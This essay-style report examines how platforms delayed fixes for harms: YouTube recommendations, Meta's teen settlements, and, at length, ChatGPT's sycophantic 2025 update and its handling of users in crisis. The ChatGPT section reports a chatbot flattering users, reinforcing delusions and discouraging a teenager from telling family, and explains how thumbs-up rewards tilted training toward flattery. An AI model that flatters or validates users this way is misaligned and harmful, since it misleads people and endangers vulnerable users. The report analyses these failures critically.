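Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, collected more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months. Each day they took the latest videos from over 1,000 news and information channels, recorded what YouTube recommended next, and used software to estimate which recommendations promoted conspiracy theories. The share that did so peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% around the start of June 2019. But when they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share rose again after May, and by February 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

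This figure and YouTube's 70% could both be accurate. The first measures what YouTube recommended and the second measures what people watched, and the rebound may have continued after YouTube's four weeks ended. Both also start from a time when conspiracy videos were unusually common, so part of the fall might have happened anyway.

Faddoul and colleagues also found that ten channels' combined share of conspiracy recommendations fell from over 20% to less than 0.5%. The combined share of five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. YouTube seemed to be acting mainly against particular channels, which left room for conspiracy videos from channels it trusted. It did much better on subjects it watched closely. The researchers found no conspiracy recommendations about the new coronavirus, although many such videos were on the site.

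Their main limitation was that they collected recommendations without logging in, so they could not measure the effect of personalisation. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) partly addresses this by using automated accounts with a viewing history. After the accounts watched videos promoting conspiracy theories about the 9/11 attacks, the share of recommended videos promoting those theories rose from 14% to 43%. It returned to its earlier level after the accounts watched videos debunking the theories. So YouTube could still recommend many more videos promoting a conspiracy theory to someone already interested in it.

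Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, checked whether conspiracy videos spread on other platforms after YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer of them. They compared trends in the sharing of YouTube links on Twitter and Reddit before and after the announcement. Sharing of conspiracy videos that YouTube had apparently stopped recommending declined on both platforms, while sharing of mainstream news rose. But Reddit users shared more videos from channels that specialised in conspiracies. YouTube does not publish a list of the videos it demotes, so the researchers had to infer which ones it had affected. They also could not measure how many people watched the videos that were shared.

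### What separated the fixes

YouTube's change applied by default, whereas Instagram users had to find Daisy and turn it on, and teenagers could dismiss TikTok's prompt. Defaults are especially important for fixes to compulsive habits or painful comparisons, because the people who most need these fixes may be the least likely to turn them on.

The narrow scope of YouTube's change also helped, so the company deserves less credit in the comparison. Borderline videos accounted for a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched, so even if nobody had watched anything else instead, YouTube would have lost less than 1% of its viewing. By contrast, Daisy altered every post on Instagram, and Facebook's brake on reshares slowed harmless posts along with the rest. YouTube's fix may have survived partly because it put so little viewing at risk. Operators can limit their losses in the same way by aiming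 a fix narrowly, but a narrow fix won't reach harms that come from large amounts of ordinary content.

A fix also needs someone whose job includes keeping it working. Meta cut the funding of Daisy's team before the launch, and as a political crisis grew, Facebook broke up two teams that dealt with political harm. At YouTube, someone kept adjusting the recommendations all year, which was necessary because publishers adapt. Faddoul and colleagues suggest video makers learning to evade the new system as one possible reason for the rebound, along with looser standards at YouTube or a switch from manual to automatic checks.

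YouTube measured how much its recommendations still led people to watch the videos it was trying to suppress, first in views and then in watch time, and published both results within the first year. TikTok also had a relevant metric but set no target for reducing it. A harm measure is useful after launch only if a bad result obliges its owner to act, such as by strengthening the fix or explaining to an executive why not. An operator's own measure is also likely to understate the harm over time, because staff will tune the system against the examples they already know how to find. Outside researchers who defined the problem differently found channels that YouTube's system was still recommending.

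## How long operators took, and what made them act

In 2016, a YouTube engineer proposed something close to the fix that YouTube adopted widely in 2019. This was one of the shorter delays. The table counts months from the first known warning inside each company, so the actual delays would be longer if there were earlier warnings that never became public.

| Case | First known warning | First proposed fix | First partial action | Fullest action | Event just before the fullest action | Months to partial / fullest action |
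|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed, tuned for MSI | Summer 2018 | April 2019 | Spring 2020 | July 2022 | Leaked documents, autumn 2021 | 21 / 48 |
| Instagram's like counts | By July 2019 | By July 2019 | May 2021 | Court order, August 2026 | Start of the states' trial | 22 / 85 |
| Scam ads on Meta's apps | By late 2024 | By late 2024 | Late 2024, then paused | No full fix by December 2026 | None | 0 / at least 24 |
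| YouTube's recommendations | By 2016 | By 2016 | June 2017 | During 2019 | Questions in Congress, December 2018 | at least 6 / at least 36 |
| ChatGPT's flattering update | April 2025 | April 2025 | April 2025 | April 2025 | Users' public complaints | under 1 / under 1 |

"Fullest action" overstates some of these measures. Facebook's 2022 change covered only political posts, and the order on like counts covers only minors in the states that settled. The YouTube figure runs to December 2019, when the company reported its results.

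The median delay across the five cases is between 36 and 48 months, whatever the delay in the scam ads case turns out to be. This is weak evidence of a typical delay, because three of the cases come from Meta and quick fixes seldom reach the public record. The ChatGPT case differs from the others in its remedy as well as its speed, since OpenAI could simply restore the previous version.

Five cases are enough to show that operators don't always act once they have a workable fix. Facebook's staff proposed a fix about 9 months after the first warning, and the company took another 39 months to launch something similar worldwide. Instagram was already testing hidden like counts in 2019.

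The events in the table are weaker evidence, because one thing can follow another by coincidence. Facebook announced its wider tests of the political change on 31 August 2021, two weeks before the Wall Street Journal's first story. The leak may have sped up the worldwide launch, but the work had started earlier, after the attack on the Capitol.

### Press, advertisers and regulators

Press stories tend to make operators act quickly on narrow problems. Facebook withdrew its Burmese translation tool after Reuters showed what it was producing. In September 2021 it paused plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13, within two weeks of the Wall Street Journal's first story. In both cases the company could give up one feature without changing its main business.

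Advertisers can also make a company act quickly when their own reputations are at stake. In March 2017, large companies pulled their ads from YouTube after The Times of London found ads like theirs running beside extremist videos. Within days, Google promised them stricter rules and more control. That June, after terrorist attacks in Britain, it said it would stop recommending supremacist and inflammatory religious videos that didn't break its rules.

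A boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020 had less financial effect. More than 1,000 companies joined, but Facebook's advertising revenue that quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier because millions of small businesses kept buying ads. Advertisers also have little reason to care about like counts, and in the scam cases some of them run the scams.

Regulators matter most when a penalty is both large and likely. Meta's staff compared scam revenue with expected fines and found the revenue larger. European law allows much bigger fines, up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that the European Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2026 against addictive design on Instagram and Facebook, including infinite scroll and autoplay. Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate a maximum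 fine would be about $14 billion. Meta can still contest the findings.

### The verdicts of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. The next day a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley, who was 20 and said that social media had hooked her in childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages.

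Neither verdict is final. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said it would appeal too. Meta says teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". It has also said it will appeal the New Mexico verdict.

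The sums alone were no great threat to Meta, whose advertising earned $6 million roughly every 13 minutes that spring and $375 million in about 14 hours. But thousands of similar lawsuits were pending. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the theoretical liability from the school districts' cases alone at almost $400 billion, according to Claims Journal.

On 6 August the judge in New Mexico's case ruled on the state's claim of public nuisance, meaning harm to something the whole public shares. The resulting order requires Meta to pay $567 million towards reducing the harm and limits under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month.

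### The consent judgment of 26 August 2026

A group of state attorneys general sued Meta in October 2023. The two sides negotiated for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), but settled only after the trial began on 18 August. Meta signed on 25 August, the same day the judge released the chat about lawyers editing slides for the head of Instagram. The terms are too detailed to draft in a day, so the chat probably didn't cause the settlement, though the trial may well have.

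Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce, on 26 August. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denies the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Its main obligations towards users under 18 are:

- A default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, which only a parent can relax. Messages and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards it.
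- A default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which still allows messaging.
- No counts of likes or reactions, on their own posts or anyone else's, unless a supervising parent restores them.
- An independent auditor, paid by Meta, with access to its staff, systems and data.

Meta must also offer teenagers a chronological feed, ban cosmetic surgery filters, and decide 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. It has six months to make most of the changes. Almost nobody switched on Instagram's 2021 like-count setting, a problem the like-count rule avoids.

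The auditor can require Meta to correct serious weaknesses, but its other recommendations are not binding, and the public will see only summaries. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Béjar as saying that the level of harm "must be independently measured". An auditor who confirms that every time limit works as written could still miss a rise in unwanted sexual advances. EPIC adds that many of the settlement's terms overlap with protections Meta already claimed to offer.

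Published totals for the settlement range from $17 billion to $18 billion, mainly because some include Texas. PPC Land added up the payment schedules and found that over ten years Meta guarantees the 51 governments $11.66 billion and may owe them another $5.02 billion. Meta also pays $75 million for the states' costs and $459 million for older privacy claims, for a maximum of $17.21 billion, of which $12.19 billion is guaranteed. Texas settled separately for just over $1 billion, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) includes that in its total of roughly $18 billion. Each guaranteed yearly instalment is less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue.

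Litigation has continued since. TikTok settled with Alabama on 25 September, days before a trial, and accepted a two-hour daily limit for teenagers there (CNA, *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*, 2026). Florida is still suing Meta. New Mexico has won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate data privacy case (Keller, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, 2026). That exceeds the maximum Meta could pay all 51 governments under the August settlement, which helps explain why a company might prefer to settle.

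### Does competition explain the delay?

An unusual clause in Meta's settlement makes some of its terms depend on what rivals do. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits, Meta's limit drops to one hour per app and its night block widens to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If the most profitable rivals also take on matching payments, Meta owes the additional $5.02 billion. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) justifies the clause on the grounds that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another".

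This is an old argument for regulation. A company may be willing to give up some engagement if its rivals do the same, but fear losing users if it acts alone. Suppose two apps are each deciding whether to limit teenagers' time. In made-up units, a limit costs an app 2 in lost advertising. If only one app has a limit, it loses a further 3 to its rival as teenagers switch. If both have one, each gains 3 because parents and legislators stop pressing for tougher rules. The first app's results are then:

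| | Rival has a limit | Rival has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| App has a limit | +1 | −5 |
| App has no limit | +3 | 0 |

The app is better off without a limit, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so neither sets a limit and both end up at 0, although both would prefer the +1 they would get if both set one. The newsletter Platformer calls Meta's clause a "game of prisoner's dilemma", the standard name for this problem. A court or legislature can solve it by imposing a limit on everyone at once.

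Researchers have since tested part of the argument by applying Meta's new limits to past records of American teenagers' phone use. Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, reports that Facebook and Instagram made up only 19.7% of the teenagers' time on five large platforms. The two-hour limit would have affected 7.7% of the teenagers if applied only to Meta's apps, and 63.1% if applied across all five platforms.

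Meta is right that its limit does little by itself. But the 63.1% figure seems to be based on a single two-hour allowance for all five platforms, which the settlement would not create. Even if every rival joined, a teenager could spend two hours a day on Meta's apps and one hour on each of the other three platforms, a total of five hours before being locked out of all five.

The 7.7% figure also weakens Meta's excuse for waiting, because if so few teenagers would reach the limit, few would have a reason to leave over it. The night block would have affected many more, 77.8% of Meta's users in the study, but would have removed only 10 minutes on the nights when it applied. The researchers used old records and could not observe anyone switching apps, so they can't say how many would have left. In Meta's own test of hidden like counts, which is better evidence on that point, people spent only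 0.29% less time in the app.

Competition explains even less about scam ads. Blocking more frauds is unlikely to drive users away from Facebook. It would reduce Meta's revenue from scammers, but that would be true even if Meta had no rivals.

The clause could also weaken Meta's terms. If a state that settled with Meta gives a rival easier terms on time limits, age checks or auditing, it must ease Meta's to match. Alabama settled with both companies, and Keller considers TikTok's commitments "pretty weak compared to Meta's". TikTok will pay Alabama $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (Jones, 2026) gives the threshold as 40. States therefore stand to gain money from deals with Meta's rivals, and some may accept weak terms to get it.

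### Scattered victims

The economist Mancur Olson offered another explanation for why companies can resist change, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. If $n$ people would share a benefit $V$ equally, each gains $V/n$, and a self-interested person will pay a cost $c$ to secure it only if

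$$\frac{V}{n} > c.$$

Even then, each person would rather let somebody else pay. Suppose a fix is worth $2 a year to each of 100 million users and would cost the company $50 million. Together the users would gain $200 million, four times the company's loss. But if getting the fix requires a $10 million lawsuit, no single user will fund it to gain $2, while the company will readily pay lawyers to protect $50 million.

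Olson's argument fits diffuse harm well, but the events of 2026 seem to contradict it. In May, after the first school district had settled, about 1,200 districts, thousands of individuals and most of the states were still suing.

Most of these plaintiffs, though, have more at stake than an ordinary user's $2. Kaley said she had suffered serious harm, and school districts say they have spent heavily on pupils' mental health. Lawyers who take a share of the winnings can profit from combining many cases, and attorneys general can win votes by suing. Olson's argument therefore predicts fairly well which harms reach court. Neither March verdict was about a feed that made millions of people slightly angrier, and it is hard to imagine who would have sued over that.

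The ChatGPT update is another exception. When users can see a chatbot's flattery on the screen and post a picture of it, complaining takes so little effort that even a tiny benefit makes it worthwhile.

Scattered people can also lose out when officials negotiate for them. Keller objects that internet users, including the children these settlements are meant to protect, had no real chance to challenge the terms.

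### Objections to liability for design

Some of Meta's harshest critics dislike the verdicts. Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs sued over design features such as infinite scroll. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that design can't be separated from content in this way. If every post on Instagram were a video of paint drying, he argues, nobody would be addicted, even with infinite scroll. Every website also has to arrange its users' posts somehow, so if arranging them counts as design, Section 230 protects almost nothing. Masnick fears that small sites will suffer along with the large ones.

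The paint example shows that content matters, but design can matter too. The same interesting video can do more harm if a notification about it wakes a 14-year-old at 2 a.m. on a school night. Masnick has a stronger case against liability for ranking, because choosing which posts to show first is close to what an editor does. Courts have so far been unsympathetic. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state's design claims against Meta to proceed despite Section 230, and in August a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech.

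The August settlement raises a different problem because it limits access to lawful speech regardless of content. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports critics' concern that such terms would be unconstitutional if a law or court order had imposed them. The settlement also affects adults, because Meta will treat new users as teenagers if it has not assessed their age within 14 days, even if they say they are adults. These objections apply much less to hiding like counts, which removes nobody's posts.

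Critics can also argue that this kind of liability punishes companies for studying their users, since much of the evidence against them comes from their own research. The objection is serious because a company may be financially better off not knowing about a harm. A court could reduce this problem by requiring companies to measure harm, but the settlement does so only in part. The auditor may see internal documents and raw data but not privileged legal advice, which gives Meta a reason to involve its lawyers in its research. Meta has also announced an independent research foundation that would receive data from users who agree to share it, but PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the settlement, so the states may have no way to hold Meta to that promise.

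## ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026: a fast rollback and a slow response

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within five days. That same spring, some users were developing delusions or telling the chatbot that they planned to kill themselves. OpenAI took until August to release a model that handled such conversations much better. Both problems involved sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users even when they are wrong or unwell.

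### How a thumbs-up became a reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) defends this signal on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

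A made-up example shows how this can happen. Someone describes a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores them 0.8 and 0.5, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If $w$ is the weight on thumbs, training favours flattery when

$$0.5(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w,$$

which means $w > 0.375$. Say that $w$ starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.1. Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, but together they raise $w$ to 0.4 and flattery wins. OpenAI describes a similar pattern. It had tested changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each looked beneficial individually. It has not published the actual weights.

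Users also press the button before they act on the advice, so a thumbs-up can't show whether the advice was good. Researchers already knew approval was an unreliable guide. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, which found that models trained to predict human preferences often chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a more accurate one.

### "Felt" slightly off

The fullest inside account of the launch is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and A/B tested the best few. The winner was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The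 product team had come to treat the return rate as an important measure.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it was off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI and three of its employees differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, which would then have recorded only that the model seemed slightly off.

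OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but new versions did not have to pass a test for it before launch. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and a chatbot that flatters an ordinary person would pass them.

OpenAI said it launched HH "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this the wrong decision. Facebook had likewise used an engagement metric to decide whether to extend a fix to its feed. OpenAI's mistake is easier to excuse, because many people in its test liked HH and the only evidence against launching was its staff's judgement.

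The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one got it to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it reduced the flattery by editing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, and on 2 May it published its post-mortem.

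In the post-mortem, OpenAI committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. This is the right lesson from HH, but it is hard to check whether OpenAI keeps the promise. A vague worry has no threshold, so someone must still decide to overrule a good test result because of it. Outsiders could judge better if OpenAI published examples of launches it had blocked this way.

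### The version OpenAI restored

The rollback was less complete than it looked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

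Altman had also received an earlier warning. In March, he and other leaders got a series of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them like nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. He forwarded the emails to several lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said this put the behaviour "on our radar".

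So HH can't have caused the first signs of trouble. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died on 11 April, two weeks before HH launched. According to the Times, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. Restoring the pre-HH version addressed users' public complaints but left hundreds of millions of people with a default model that had a milder form of the same fault.

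### Users in delusion or crisis

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The people it identified included Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto who came to believe he had invented a formula that could break the internet. These cases show that ChatGPT encouraged some people's delusions, but not how often it does so. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so 50 cases would be one user in 16 million, but reporters almost certainly didn't find every case.

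OpenAI could have searched conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, as its investigations team already did for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Brooks's conversations, told Fortune (2025) that the company had software that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks. He said this signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Brooks also reported the problem repeatedly and described the psychological harm in detail. According to Adler, support staff replied with generic messages, including advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the trust and safety team.

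Adler is a critic of his former employer, and an outsider can't see everything the company did with a complaint. But his account fits the Times's reporting, and it describes a company that failed both to measure the problem and to escalate it internally.

Some employees had raised concerns years earlier. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, said some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she had tested how OpenAI's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She was worried because vulnerable people were using the technology through Replika, an app for creating AI companions.

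OpenAI also had a study from the autumn of 2024, in which its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked another 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. The chatbot's humanlike voice made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This was only a correlation, but it was a good reason to look at the heaviest users.

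The researchers thought of a simple precaution, a prompt suggesting a break after a very long session. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it, and that some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but adding a reminder to take a break requires much less evidence than withdrawing a model.

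### Half a million people a week

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were showing signs of crisis. The last column applies its percentages to 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

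The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice, and they include people whose distress has nothing to do with ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially as its methods improved. Mental health professionals interviewed by the Times thought the company might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. If ChatGPT's users are typical, that is 40 to 120 million people. But those figures estimate how many people might be susceptible, while OpenAI counted people with visible symptoms in a single week.

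OpenAI published these estimates along with evidence that its latest model update had helped. It estimated that, in actual use, responses that fell short of its standards had become 65% less common in conversations about severe mental illness and suicide, and about 80% less common where users seemed emotionally reliant. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers.

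An automated test showed a larger improvement: on more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92% between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. The August model was therefore bound to score poorly, and 27% is a poor measure of its usual behaviour. Even the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable.

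All of these figures measure what ChatGPT wrote. To know whether fewer people are being harmed, a company also has to find out what happened to users afterwards, which is much harder.

### Experiments on flattery

The best experimental evidence on sycophancy concerns ordinary arguments rather than psychosis. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

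The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. Participants considered a conflict with another person and received either sycophantic or less sycophantic responses. In one experiment, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. After a single interaction, those who got sycophantic responses were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and preferred it.

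The last result helps explain HH's success in its A/B test, because a change can harm people's judgement and still win their approval. But the researchers measured what people thought and intended straight after a conversation. They did not show that flattery makes people psychotic, or that its effects last.

Evidence on delusions is still mostly observational. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of delusional users' conversations, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the analysis started with delusional users, it can't establish how many other people had similar conversations and came to no harm.

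When OpenAI tested HH, it could have answered the causal question by comparing signs of psychosis or mania among people who had HH and people who didn't. Ordinary A/B tests tend to miss harms this rare. But if software could recognise every case, about 570,000 users in each group would have been enough to detect a 20% rise from 0.07%, by the standard formula. Each group would have been less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The comparison would have required OpenAI to be looking for such signs already, which it wasn't doing.

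### GPT-5 and the retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, agreed with users less and challenged delusional thinking more. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested it with psychiatrists at Stanford that October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised its specific advice but said it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had improved at this. The company later added summaries that carry signs of risk over from earlier conversations. OpenAI reported that these summaries improved safe responses by 39% in its tests on suicide and self-harm and by 52% in its tests on harm to others.

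OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Some users hated the new model, which they found cold, and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which could be as many as 800,000 people. Many users protested online under the slogan "#keep4o", and some described the model as a companion they relied on.

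The protests put OpenAI in a difficult position. The people most attached to GPT-4o may have been those it was harming, but they may also have been lonely people it was helping, and abruptly removing a companion can cause distress. OpenAI compromised by keeping GPT-4o available for about six months after it had a safer model, even though it knew GPT-4o was sycophantic. During those months, it could have followed GPT-4o users who agreed to be studied and found out how many were getting better or worse.

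Meanwhile, OpenAI kept adding protections. By November 2025 it was searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents could get an alert if a child seemed to be planning self-harm. In May 2026 it began letting adults nominate a friend or relative whom the company may notify if the user seems to be at risk (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

The last feature is optional, so it will miss anyone who doesn't set it up, as Instagram's like-count setting did. That may include the people who are hiding the most. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Someone who kept such thoughts from all of them might not have nominated any of them. But a system that alerted relatives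 without permission could stop people from confiding at all, so OpenAI had good reason to ask for consent.

### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which matters because the heaviest users have the longest conversations. It faced five wrongful death suits by that November and dozens of private suits by October 2026. *'Tell Everyone'* (Cole, 2026) describes one of the later cases, in which a 40-year-old man died by suicide after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

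Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and British Columbia followed in September with a suit over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. According to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which won users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends.

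The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from working on self-improving AI unless the company can make sure that such systems will act in line with human values, which goes well beyond protecting ChatGPT's users. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, as New Mexico's did against Meta. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) suggests the result may depend on whether judges and juries think OpenAI told the truth about its product. That would make the company's internal warnings at least as important as the science. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech, that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened the app, and that it has since added strong protections. The second argument may well be true of many users,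 but ChatGPT could still have made their crises worse, as the suits allege.

OpenAI replied that it had built "age-specific protections into our product that many other AI products lack", and that no system can be perfect. It said teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Neither figure rules out serious harm to a few teenagers. If 1% of teenagers spent five hours a day on ChatGPT, they would add only three minutes to the average.

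Outside tests of the protections have been less favourable. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with extra guardrails and parental controls. Within about two months, Common Sense Media, which had helped test GPT-5 a year earlier, found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

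### Who reads the conversations

OpenAI relies on people to judge the worst conversations its software flags. In August 2025 the company said it directed users with suicidal intent to helplines and sent plans to harm others to "a small team" of human reviewers, who could ban accounts (OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*). Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of messages it has to search.

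A tiny group of reviewers would struggle with the volume. If each reviewer could judge 100 long conversations a day, OpenAI would need roughly 2,400 reviewers to look at one conversation a week from each of the 1.2 million users who mention suicidal plans. Software therefore has to select which conversations people read, and users are overlooked when it selects wrongly.

OpenAI does pay contractors to read conversations, but to improve its models. Leaked documents show them reading users' prompts, some sensitive and personal, according to Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, puts their number in the hundreds. Rating answers takes less training than judging whether someone is in danger, so OpenAI couldn't simply reassign these contractors to that work. But their hiring shows that OpenAI can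 recruit readers in large numbers. Users may reasonably dislike both kinds of reading.

### Why one fix took days and the other took months

OpenAI started to reduce HH's flattery three days after it began the rollout. After the March emails, it took about five months to release GPT-5, seven to publish its estimates of users in crisis, and eleven to retire GPT-4o.

| Step | The flattering update | Users in delusion or crisis |
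|---|---|---|
| Measure | Users posted examples at once | No search for distress in spring 2025; estimates in October |
| Establish the cause | One update, days old | Still disputed |
| Report upward | Executives could see the complaints | Emails reached Altman in March; Brooks's reports stalled at support |
| Decide | By 27 April | Break reminders shelved for months |
| Change the system | Edit the prompt, restore GG | Train new models, persuade users to give up GPT-4o |
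| Check | GG was also sycophantic | Fewer bad responses; effect on users unknown |

A lack of reports explains little of the gap, because Altman had the emails before HH existed. Much of the delay in the spring came from a lack of measurement. OpenAI had no count of affected users, so it couldn't tell whether a few dozen strange emails reflected a handful of people or half a million. It could have made a first estimate by reading a random sample of conversations, as its safety team did after GPT-5 came out.

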